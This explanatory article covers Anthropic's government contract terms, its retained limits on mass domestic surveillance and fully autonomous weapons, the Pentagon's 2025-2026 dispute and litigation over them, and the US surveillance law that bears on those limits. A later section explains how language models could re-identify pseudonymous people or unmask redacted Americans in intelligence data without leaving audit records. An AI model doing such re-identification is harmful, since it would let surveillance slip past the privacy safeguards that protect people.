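# Limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in AI developers' government contracts, and the pressure to remove them

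## How AI developers came to set conditions on government use

Some contracts between AI developers and governments restrict how the government may use the developer's models. The best-known case involves Anthropic, an American company whose main product is the large language model Claude. Anthropic relaxed many of its ordinary rules for US defence and intelligence agencies but still prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human taking part in the decision. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked the company to drop both prohibitions, and Anthropic refused. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and shut it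 out of defence work.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military uses the company's AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon rather than a private company makes military decisions, but argued that a few uses were either beyond what the technology could reliably do or harmful to democracy. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, traces the company's conditions to thin law and policy on military AI, which led developers to try to set limits through their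 terms of sale. Rosen thinks contracts are a poor substitute for public rules.

### Usage policies and why they bind a customer

A usage policy is a developer's published list of what customers may not do with its models. The same general-purpose model can draft a parking notice or sort intercepted phone calls, so a developer cannot control how people use it by choosing what to build. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests and run filters that block others, but for everything else it relies on the terms of sale.

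Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or reseller and end users of other companies' products built on it. Some of its prohibitions, such as the one on human trafficking, cover conduct that is already a crime, but others cover much of the daily work of a police force, an intelligence service or an army. The current policy prohibits using Claude to track a person's movements, communications or associations without consent, or to suggest whom to investigate or arrest. It also prohibits using Claude for facial recognition, predictive policing or battlefield management, to design weapons, or to develop or operate software for targeting and fire control. An agency that accepted the public policy could use Claude for paperwork and general research but hardly for its main mission.

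A published usage policy becomes binding only when a contract includes it. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers of Google's cloud service incorporated its policy by reference. Customers could use Claude only in compliance with the policy, which Anthropic could update, and had to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. If a user breaks the rules, Anthropic may issue a warning, slow or limit the user's access, or cut it off.

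Federal agencies get a version that fits procurement law. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies buying through the reseller Carahsoft again allow use only in compliance with the policy, and they require the agency to answer reasonable requests for information about what it is doing. But Anthropic has less freedom to change the policy, because a revision normally takes effect only with the next order, unless the agency buys more services before then or a change in the law requires the revision. If the agency thinks the change is material, the two sides must negotiate.

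These federal terms give Anthropic weak remedies. Anthropic may suspend or end an agency's access for a breach, as far as federal contract law permits. But it must also keep performing while any dispute is pending and comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the government official who administers the contract. These provisions are in tension, and an agency accused of misuse would presumably rely on the second. Anthropic's leverage is mainly the threat to withdraw the service, because the terms give it little financial recourse. They cap most damages at the previous twelve months' fees. Customers must usually cover Anthropic's losses when their misuse leads to a lawsuit, but the terms exempt federal agencies that are subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which restricts spending commitments Congress has not funded.

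### How a model reaches an agency

Agencies can sign a contract directly with an AI developer, as the Pentagon did in July 2025, or order from the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. The schedule is a catalogue of products with prices and terms already negotiated. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* announced that Claude had been added to it. Agencies can also buy from the catalogue through a company other than the developer, such as Carahsoft.

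Agencies can also get Claude through cloud companies. An agency that already rents computing from Amazon Web Services can run Claude there, in an environment that meets government security standards. A contractor can also build the model into its own product. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, has put Claude into software that runs on classified networks, so analysts can use the model without dealing with Anthropic. Rosen notes that Palantir is also the main channel through which Anthropic's models reach the UK Ministry of Defence.

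How the government gets access to a model determines who has agreed to what, and with whom. When the Pentagon used Claude on partners' platforms, those partners had agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic wrote for Pentagon work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described that policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Some defence contractors are a step further removed, because they deliver products that contain Claude or that they made with its help. An order to remove Anthropic from defence work therefore reaches well beyond the Pentagon's own subscriptions.

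### Government exceptions and retained limits

Anthropic's public policy allows the company to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", tailored to the customer's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. No outside body has to approve an exception, and the policy does not name the agencies that have one.

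People often call the result a "carve-out", which is confusing because the word has two opposite meanings. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out*, a commentary on the public policy, uses it for an exception to the policy's long list of bans, which lets governments do things that would get a private user suspended. In an argument about a contract for "all lawful uses", the word more naturally means the two bans that remain as exceptions to that general permission.

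A *government exception* is a contract term that lets a selected agency do something the public usage policy forbids. A *retained limit* is a prohibition that still applies to the agency after the exception. Foreign intelligence analysis fell under a government exception. The Pentagon wanted to remove the retained limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and replace them with a clause allowing "any lawful use" or "all lawful uses", which would have left no retained limits.

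### Anthropic's government business, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models were available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's service for government work. It had also written its first government exceptions, for what it called "carefully selected government agencies". By November it had a partnership with Palantir.

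Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, and the Pentagon began using it through partner platforms in March 2025. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only people who work in classified environments can use the models. They refuse less often when given classified material, and Anthropic also improved their understanding of intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security.

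Claude Gov is different from a government exception, because a model's readiness to answer is separate from a customer's permission to ask. The model's behaviour was the obstacle at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov in the Pentagon was nearly the reverse case, since Anthropic had loosened the model for this kind of work and the two retained limits were terms of an agreement.

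Meanwhile, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025, the GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified government data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the clearance came while the usage restrictions were in place, and that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

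On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a legally binding instrument that funds research and prototypes and is exempt from some of the regulations that govern ordinary federal contracts (Calibre Defence, *Defence AI*, 2025). Anthropic was to find out where its models would help the Pentagon most, build prototypes tuned on the department's data, and advise on how adversaries might use AI. A month later the company and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

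The administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the July award, according to Rosen. That makes it harder to argue that the limits were unworkable from the start, but it does not show that the Pentagon had to keep accepting them. The department objected when it wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department-wide AI platform, and a customer planning much wider use has an ordinary reason to ask for wider terms. Even the judge who ruled against the government over the exclusion said it was free to choose another vendor.

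### Why a limit on domestic surveillance matters

The surveillance limit matters especially to people who worry that AI will concentrate political power. A government that wants to watch a large population has needed people to read messages, follow up location records and decide who deserves attention. At scale this has taken a great many officials, who can refuse, leak, resign or work slowly, so a leader has needed most of them to cooperate. If a model can do the reading and sorting, a few willing officials may be enough, and the others can no longer obstruct the work. In a January 2026 essay that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, Amodei made a related argument, calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". People can hold this worry without believing that the Pentagon planned any such programme,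 because it concerns what the technology makes possible. The argument is weaker as a defence of one company's contract term, because an agency that Anthropic turns away can take the work to another developer. The limit protects much less if competitors do not hold to it and the law does not require it.

### Timeline, September 2025 to November 2026

The Pentagon first objected in about September 2025, two months after the award, according to the Washington Times (2026). The dates for the court cases that followed come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* and the California court's order.

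- **About September 2025:** The Pentagon asks Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude.
- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- **27 February 2026:** President Trump bars Anthropic from federal agencies; Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
- **9 March 2026:** Anthropic sues in two courts, under two different supply chain laws.
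- **26 March 2026:** Judge Rita Lin, in California, grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction.
- **27 August 2026:** Lin rules that the designation before her court was illegal.
- **25 September 2026:** The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upholds the designation under the other law.
- **13 October 2026:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which is still open in November.

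## What Anthropic's government exceptions permit and forbid

Anthropic gives notice of its government exceptions in one sentence near the start of its public usage policy. Anthropic hardly needs the sentence, since it can sign whatever contract it likes with an agency, but everyone else can learn from it that a government customer may be working under different rules. *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the earliest version in the policy's published history, did not include the sentence. Anthropic added it in the version of 6 June 2024 and kept it word for word in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026.

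### The conditions for an exception

An exception must fit the customer's mission and legal powers, so a public health agency would be unlikely to get terms for reading intercepted messages. Anthropic must also judge the remaining restrictions and safeguards "adequate to mitigate" the harms that its published policy addresses. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would have removed this last condition.

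The conditions are otherwise loose. The sentence lists no prohibitions that Anthropic can never waive, so the company could relax its rules on weapons or censorship if it thought the remaining safeguards adequate. The sentence also applies to any government, not only the American one. And "mitigate" is weaker than "prevent", so Anthropic can accept some added risk in return for the benefits of the work.

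An agency without an exception must follow Anthropic's public usage policy. Anthropic's terms for agencies that order through Carahsoft included a copy of the June 2024 version. Under those terms, words such as "including" and "for example" are "not limiting". Each section of the policy introduces its prohibitions with "This includes", so the lists are only examples, and a form of surveillance may be prohibited even if no bullet point describes it.

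### Foreign intelligence analysis

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent or deter it.

Without the exception, Anthropic's public policy would have prohibited much of this work. The policy at the time prohibited tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and intelligence analysts rarely have the consent of the people whose messages they analyze. For this one kind of work, the exception relied on the agency's legal authority instead of the person's consent.

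The wording is fairly narrow. The intelligence must be foreign, and "analysis" suggests interpreting material an agency already holds rather than collecting more or acting on the results. But Anthropic defined neither term in the announcement, and it introduced its examples with "such as", so they are not a complete list of what an agency may do.

Anthropic also limited the exception, "at present", to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In June 2024 the restriction excluded none of the company's released models, because none was above ASL-2. That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, according to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), a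 summary of reporting by The Verge.

It is unclear what happened to the restriction after that. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, before any ASL-3 model was on sale, so its early use was compatible with the restriction. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it lifted the restriction or that it kept its stronger models out of intelligence work, and its current usage policy does not mention safety levels. The restriction probably lapsed as new models replaced old ones, because a customer that Anthropic was building special models for would have had little reason to accept outdated ones.

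The restriction never offered much protection against surveillance, because the safety levels mainly concern dangers such as help with biological weapons. An ASL-2 model can already read and sort large numbers of messages.

### Which rules stayed in place

Anthropic has published two different descriptions of the restrictions that remain under its foreign intelligence exception. In June 2024, it announced that all its other restrictions still applied, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations, but the announcement did not mention domestic surveillance. A help-centre page titled "Exceptions to our Usage Policy" has nearly the same list but adds domestic surveillance, in the wording that forum users quoted during the dispute with the Pentagon. The help centre's index, Anthropic's *Safeguards*, still listed the page in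 May 2026.

The omission in 2024 probably did not amount to permission, because the exception covered only foreign intelligence and all other restrictions remained whether or not the announcement listed them. Neither the June 2024 policy nor the current one has a rule specifically about domestic surveillance. The surveillance rule protects anyone who has not consented, wherever they live. Domestic surveillance becomes a separate category only when Anthropic allows foreign intelligence analysis, which leaves roughly the domestic part of the ban in place. Neither description makes clear whether "domestic" depends on where a person is, their citizenship or the purpose of the inquiry.

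The help-centre wording is also looser in that it presents foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic "may allow", whereas the announcement described exceptions the company had already written. Some critics have pointed out that an example does not rule out other exceptions. They argue that Anthropic could relax the rule on disinformation for a different agency and the page would still be accurate. The wording permits this reading, though the page is more naturally read as a promise that the listed rules stay in place for every government customer.

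By 2026, the prohibitions listed on Anthropic's help-centre page were broader than the two limits it was defending at the Pentagon. The page still prohibited domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons, while the two limits covered only *mass* domestic surveillance and *fully autonomous* weapons. The page's prohibitions would cover a missile aimed by a human operator or the tracking of one American's phone, but the two limits don't clearly cover either. Anthropic had evidently given the Pentagon wider exceptions than the one it announced in 2024.

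### How the surveillance rules changed

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the public rules since September 2023, two of them from June 2024.

Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited businesses from gathering information on a person or group in order to track them. It also prohibited "any law enforcement application", except when US police used it for back-office work, such as summarising documents, or to find missing persons. In June 2024 Anthropic put its rules on surveillance, policing and censorship into one section. It kept the ban on police use but no longer limited the exceptions to US police, and it added a ban on identifying content to censor on behalf of a government.

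The September 2025 version simplified the rules on police work. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the list of exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses the company permitted, and that the new, clearer wording "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". The policy still restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and still permits back-office and analytical work.

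The November 2026 version is much more detailed. The table compares it with the version of 6 June 2024, before the 2025 rewording.

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking without consent | Covers physical location, emotional state and communication | Covers location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications and associations, and also a person's property |
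| Stored data | No specific rule | Covers "analysis of previously collected data" as well as live tracking |
| Criminal justice decisions | No determinations, for example on parole or sentencing | No making or suggesting decisions, from opening an investigation to early release |
| Other police work | Prohibited, except back-office work and searches for missing persons | Prohibited if it involves monitoring in investigations or impairs liberty, civil liberties or human rights |
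| Surveillance tools | No specific rule | No building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance |
| Scoring people's trustworthiness | Prohibited | Prohibited without notification or consent |

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, based partly on new patterns of surveillance misuse the company had seen over the past year. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, highlights that searching old logs or chat histories to track individuals now breaks the policy as plainly as tracking them live. Cornelißen also doubts that such changes are ever only clarifications, since a customer or a legal department can hold a team to whatever the text now spells out.

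The default for police work has reversed since June 2024. Police could then use Claude only for purposes on a short list, but they can now use it for anything that no rule prohibits, as long as the use does not impair people's rights. The two approaches may well lead to the same result for uses that Anthropic had already considered, but a use that nobody had foreseen was prohibited in 2024 and may be allowed today.

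The 2024 policy expressly let police analyse data to find missing persons. The current policy has no such exception, and a missing person cannot consent to a search of their phone records. Anthropic said in 2025 that it still supported the analytical uses it had already permitted, so it would probably not object to such a search. But a police force reading only the current policy could easily conclude that it prohibits one.

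Rijo points out that the new policy also lets Anthropic act against a customer when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 policy let it act if it learned of one. A new version of the policy normally binds a federal agency only from its next order, so two agencies may be using the same model under different rules.

### Three requests

Hypothetical requests are a good way to find out where the rules are clear and where they run out.

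#### An analyst studies a foreign network

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency wants Claude to work out who runs a group of foreign accounts that pose as local news outlets, using a file of the accounts' posts and messages. Anthropic's public policy prohibits this because the analyst would be tracking people's online activities and associations without their consent. The prohibition applies even though the agency has already collected the data. If the agency has the foreign intelligence exception, the analyst can use Claude for this, since Anthropic lists identifying covert influence campaigns as an example of what the exception allows.

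The exception does not let the analyst ask Claude to write posts under false names to confuse the network, or to write code to break into its servers. The first would conflict with the rule on disinformation and the second with the rule on malicious cyber operations. It is less clear whether the agency could have Claude build a permanent tool for sorting such files, because the current public policy prohibits building surveillance tools and the exception mentions only analysis.

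The published texts also don't cover what happens if one of the accounts turns out to belong to an American living in Chicago. The work is still for foreign intelligence, but part of it now concerns someone in the United States. Surveillance law has procedures for this situation, but Anthropic's public description of its exception doesn't include any. The agency could stop, remove the American's messages or carry on, and defend any of these choices as consistent with the description.

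#### An FBI contractor tracks a US resident's posts

The public policy clearly prohibits a contractor for the FBI from using Claude to follow a US resident's social media posts. Customers may not track a person's online activities without consent, and the policy specifically prohibits "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". It applies to the contractor as it does to any other user, even if the contractor reaches Claude through a cloud company. The policy has no exception for posts that anyone can read. The FBI may have a legal basis for the monitoring, but the policy still requires the resident's own consent.

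Edwards (2025), in *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic's law enforcement AI limits*, relayed complaints from two senior officials that companies working with the FBI and the Secret Service could not get Claude to do surveillance tasks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* contrasts Anthropic's surveillance rule with OpenAI's, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so might permit legal monitoring.

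Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* makes the answer slightly less clear. It prohibits using agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent". Under that wording, the contractor might only have to notify the resident, but the main policy requires consent and presumably prevails.

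A government exception could make the case harder. The FBI also does counterintelligence work, and if it suspected the resident of working for a foreign government, it could describe the same monitoring as foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic has said that the ban on domestic surveillance remains, which suggests it would refuse, but without a definition of "domestic", the FBI could argue that the ban doesn't apply. An exception for the FBI might not cover its contractor, since the policy refers to contracts with "governmental customers". At the Pentagon, however, outside companies worked under terms that Anthropic had written for the department.

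The limit retained in the Pentagon's terms would probably not stop the contractor, because it concerns mass surveillance and the contractor is following one person.

#### An agency merges location data on a whole city

The third case involves commercially available information, which is personal data that agencies can buy from companies without a warrant. Suppose an agency has bought from several data brokers the location histories of most phones in an American city, and wants Claude to merge them into one database.

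Whether the public policy permits an analysis depends largely on what the agency will do with the result. An agency may count how many people cross a certain bridge each morning, because the policy permits aggregated or anonymised analysis. If it wants to see where each phone is overnight and work out whose it is, the policy prohibits the work both as tracking people's movements through previously collected data and, separately, as identifying people from pseudonymous activity in order to surveil them.

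The agency merges the records before it does either of these, and the rules don't clearly cover merging. The rule against building profiles from several sources applies to profiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties, and the agency may be keeping the database to itself. The rule against aggregating personal information applies when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. An agency could claim that it has no such aim yet and only wants to organize its records. Anthropic's best option would be to cite the new ban on building surveillance tools, but it would have to show that the agency intended to use the database for tracking.

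The policy is also unclear about consent. It allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as in a consumer app where the user has opted in. Many of the phones' owners probably tapped "agree" in the weather app or game that passed on their location, but few people who install a weather app expect a government agency to study their movements. Anthropic presumably means agreement to the specific use, but the policy doesn't say so, and a broker could cite the opt-in as consent.

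The foreign intelligence exception might allow the same project for a city abroad. For an American city, the agency would need an exception to the rule on domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon's terms still prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Collecting the movements of a whole city's population ought to fall under that prohibition. The agency could reply that surveillance begins only when an official looks up a particular person in the database. Anthropic's public documents contain no definition that would settle the question. An "any lawful use" clause would allow the project, because agencies can generally buy such data lawfully.

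### The criticism that exceptions are secret

Anthropic's contracts with agencies may well fill some of these gaps, but the public cannot read them. ConductAtlas objects that the public prohibitions, including those on weapons and surveillance, may not apply to government customers, that the decision to grant exceptions rests entirely on Anthropic's judgment, and that the company has no mechanism for disclosing which ones it has granted. Other critics suspect that very few Anthropic employees have seen the contracts for classified work, which would make it harder for staff to press the company to keep its word. They want Anthropic to promise to publish every exception it makes.

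In its public answer, Anthropic mostly emphasizes the care it takes. In June 2024 it described its exceptions as "carefully calibrated" to allow beneficial uses and promised to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly. In 2025 it added that it would keep reviewing its policies with outside policymakers, subject experts and civil society groups. Neither statement includes a promise to publish the exceptions or the results of the evaluations, so the objection about secrecy remains largely unanswered.

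Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an intelligence agency will not let a supplier publish details of how the agency uses a model. But Anthropic could publish the kinds of exception it grants without naming the agency or the operation, as it did for foreign intelligence analysis in 2024. It could also publish its definition of "domestic surveillance", which would answer several of the questions above without revealing anything about a customer.

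The objection to Anthropic's sole judgment is weaker. An agency that gets an exception must still have legal authority for the work, so Anthropic's judgment is a condition on top of the law. It is a poor safeguard if the company judges badly or wants the contract too much, but removing it would leave the agency with fewer restrictions.

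## What a surveillance limit adds to existing law

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic's surveillance limit was unnecessary. Hegseth said mass domestic surveillance was already illegal, The Washington Times reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who led the talks with Anthropic, said the same and added that department policy also barred it. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in such surveillance but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*.

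This claim is hard to test because "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in US law. Lawfare, a national security law site, points out that some of it is legal. For example, the Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its door and compare their faces with pictures of known terrorists. But targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". The limit may therefore be redundant for some activities but not others.

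If the limit were redundant, the Pentagon would have given up no lawful activity by accepting it, but it had another reason to refuse. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department would follow existing surveillance law but would not let suppliers determine its rules. Even a contract term that repeats a law word for word can give the supplier a say in what the words mean and grounds for withdrawing its product.

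### The Fourth Amendment and data that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts hold that the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, for example by tapping an American's phone inside the country. Investigators normally need a warrant to conduct a search, and a judge grants one only on probable cause.

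Courts long made an exception for information that people give to a company, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, customers lose their expectation of privacy in what they hand over. The exception came to cover far more information once phones and apps began sending companies a record of most of daily life.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone had connected to. It held that the government needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of these records. The Court reasoned that such records show nearly everywhere a person goes, cover everyone rather than only suspects, and let police trace past movements.

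The Supreme Court went further in June 2026, when *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) held that obtaining even a couple of hours of Google's phone location data was a search. Police had found a bank robber by asking Google which phones were near a credit union at the time of the robbery. Google's records placed a phone to within about twenty metres and averaged 720 readings a day, against 101 for the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service, but the Court said he had not shared the data in the ordinary sense. The vote was 6–3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

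These decisions partly support the Pentagon's claim. If the Pentagon ordered phone companies to hand over the movements of a whole city without a warrant, it would be breaking the law. But in both cases the government got the data through legal process, not by buying it.

### Data that agencies buy

*Commercially Available Information*, a page on the intelligence agencies' public website, defines the term to exclude anything the agencies obtain through compulsion, such as a court order. The agencies maintain that *Carpenter* applies only to compulsion. On that view, an agency needs a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company but not to buy a similar history from a data broker.

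*Chatrie* may weaken this position. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that phone users do not share private information with companies in a way that lets it be "freely passed on to the government". A broker that sells location histories to an agency is passing them on, so a court could well extend her reasoning to the sale. Until one does, the agencies can keep treating their purchases as lawful.

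The National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of most Americans in bulk under the Patriot Act, until Congress banned the practice in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. EPIC, a privacy organisation, regards government purchases from data brokers as a way around that ban.

The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys such data but has not disclosed how much. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects what journalists and members of Congress have found. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency received smartphone location data that included devices in the United States. Several military branches reportedly bought access to an internet traffic database that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing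 history.

In a January 2022 report, which the government released in June 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned that the data intelligence agencies buy could increase the government's power to "peer into private lives to levels that may exceed our constitutional traditions" (CBS News, 2023). The panel also found that the agencies did not know how much of this data they held or what they were doing with it, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023).

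The agencies adopted a common framework for purchased data in May 2024. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data, meaning data that includes a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or reveals their "pattern of life" over an extended period. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset meets either test and which protections to apply. Just Security notes that the framework does not list location data as sensitive.

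In June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's separate rules on national security AI with a memorandum that requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but gives no details of how. A fuller policy was due in September. The Pentagon therefore has policies that apply to purchased data, as Michael said, but they leave most of the hard decisions to the agency that wants to use the data.

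### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The Pentagon also holds Americans' messages that intelligence agencies picked up while watching foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the types of intelligence they may seek and the procedures they must follow about once a year. There were roughly 350,000 targets in 2025.

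The agencies may not use Section 702 to target US persons, who are mainly citizens and lawful permanent residents, or anyone inside the United States. But if a target in Istanbul emails a cousin in Ohio, the cousin's replies go into the database too. The agencies call this incidental collection. They have been unable to estimate how often it happens, according to their guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

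An analyst can then search the database for the cousin's name or email address. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the FBI did not track all its searches, so the real numbers may be higher. The surveillance court has found "persistent and widespread" violations of the search rules, including searches for people arrested at protests. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the Justice Department must now audit every FBI search for a US person.

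Whether these searches need a warrant is disputed. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already has. The surveillance court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025, however, a federal district court in New York became the first to require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the appeal as still pending.

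Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress was deadlocked over the same question. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that Congress first extended the deadline by ten days. Congress then moved it to 12 June, but that extension ran out too. Democrats had turned against another extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

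The surveillance continued after the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the law's transition rules keep existing court authorisations in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a new year-long one in March. Once it expires, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target. In November, supporters of Section 702 were trying to revive it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026).

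Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's permission to use Claude changes with the law, without Anthropic's agreement. It would shrink if Congress restored Section 702 with a warrant requirement and grow if Congress widened the programme. A retained limit, by contrast, stays the same until both parties renegotiate it.

### Executive Order 12333

American agencies conduct much of their surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333 rather than FISA. The order permits them to collect communications overseas in bulk, without naming a target, and courts do not supervise this collection. In one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Collection under the order almost certainly produces far more data than Section 702, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

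This data also includes calls to and from Americans. The Defense Department and other agencies follow rules similar to those for Section 702. The agencies must generally delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. They replace Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1" and limit who may search the data and why. But the executive branch writes and enforces these rules, and it can change them.

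The Pentagon's claim is therefore true of the mass surveillance people probably imagine first, in which the government taps everyone's phones. It is much weaker for data that an agency has bought or has collected while watching foreigners. Most of the law's strict requirements apply when the government obtains information by force. The rules on what an agency may do with information it already has are looser, and that is the stage at which AI models are used.

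### Amodei's argument from aggregation

On 26 February 2026, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei made this gap the centre of his case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He conceded that some AI-driven mass surveillance might be legal, but only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

His argument starts from the fact that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A record of a pharmacy visit, a search for train times or a twenty-dollar donation is innocuous by itself, but together such records may reveal an illness, an affair or a plan to attend a demonstration. Powerful AI can combine them for everyone, "automatically and at massive scale". A law that checks each acquisition separately will therefore fail to address the harm, which comes from combining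 the records.

The intelligence community had accepted most of this two years earlier. ODNI (2024), which coordinates the agencies, wrote in a statement on its 2024 framework that data which seems harmless by itself can raise serious privacy concerns "in the aggregate" when agencies have sophisticated tools to analyse it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Carpenter*, where it protected "the whole of" a person's movements even though anyone on the street could have seen each of them.

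Agencies were combining location data, financial records and social media posts in Palantir's software well before large language models existed, so one objection is that none of this is new. Just Security accepts that the practice is older, but argues that earlier tools mostly matched records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number. Language models can recognise people from the content and style of their writing. In recent studies, they matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in anonymised interviews. They can also infer someone's politics from text that never mentions politics, so an analyst could ask a model who in a city is likely to join a protest.

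This ability also weakens protections for Americans that depend on the analyst being human. The rules on searching Section 702 data apply when someone enters an American's name or email address, which leaves a record for auditors. A model that searches by meaning can find the same American without anyone entering either. It might also identify an American whose name is replaced with "USP1" from other details in a report, without a formal request to reveal the name.

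A better objection is that models make mistakes. In one study, five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. The "comprehensive picture of any person's life" that Amodei describes may therefore be partly false. That is a reason to doubt the usefulness of such surveillance, but it hardly makes people in the database safer, since a false connection could put them on a watchlist.

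### What it would cost to read a million lives

Amodei's argument depends on scale, and a rough calculation helps to show how much AI changes it. Suppose an agency has bought a year of records on a million people and wants a written profile of each. The prices, wages and reading speeds here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change:

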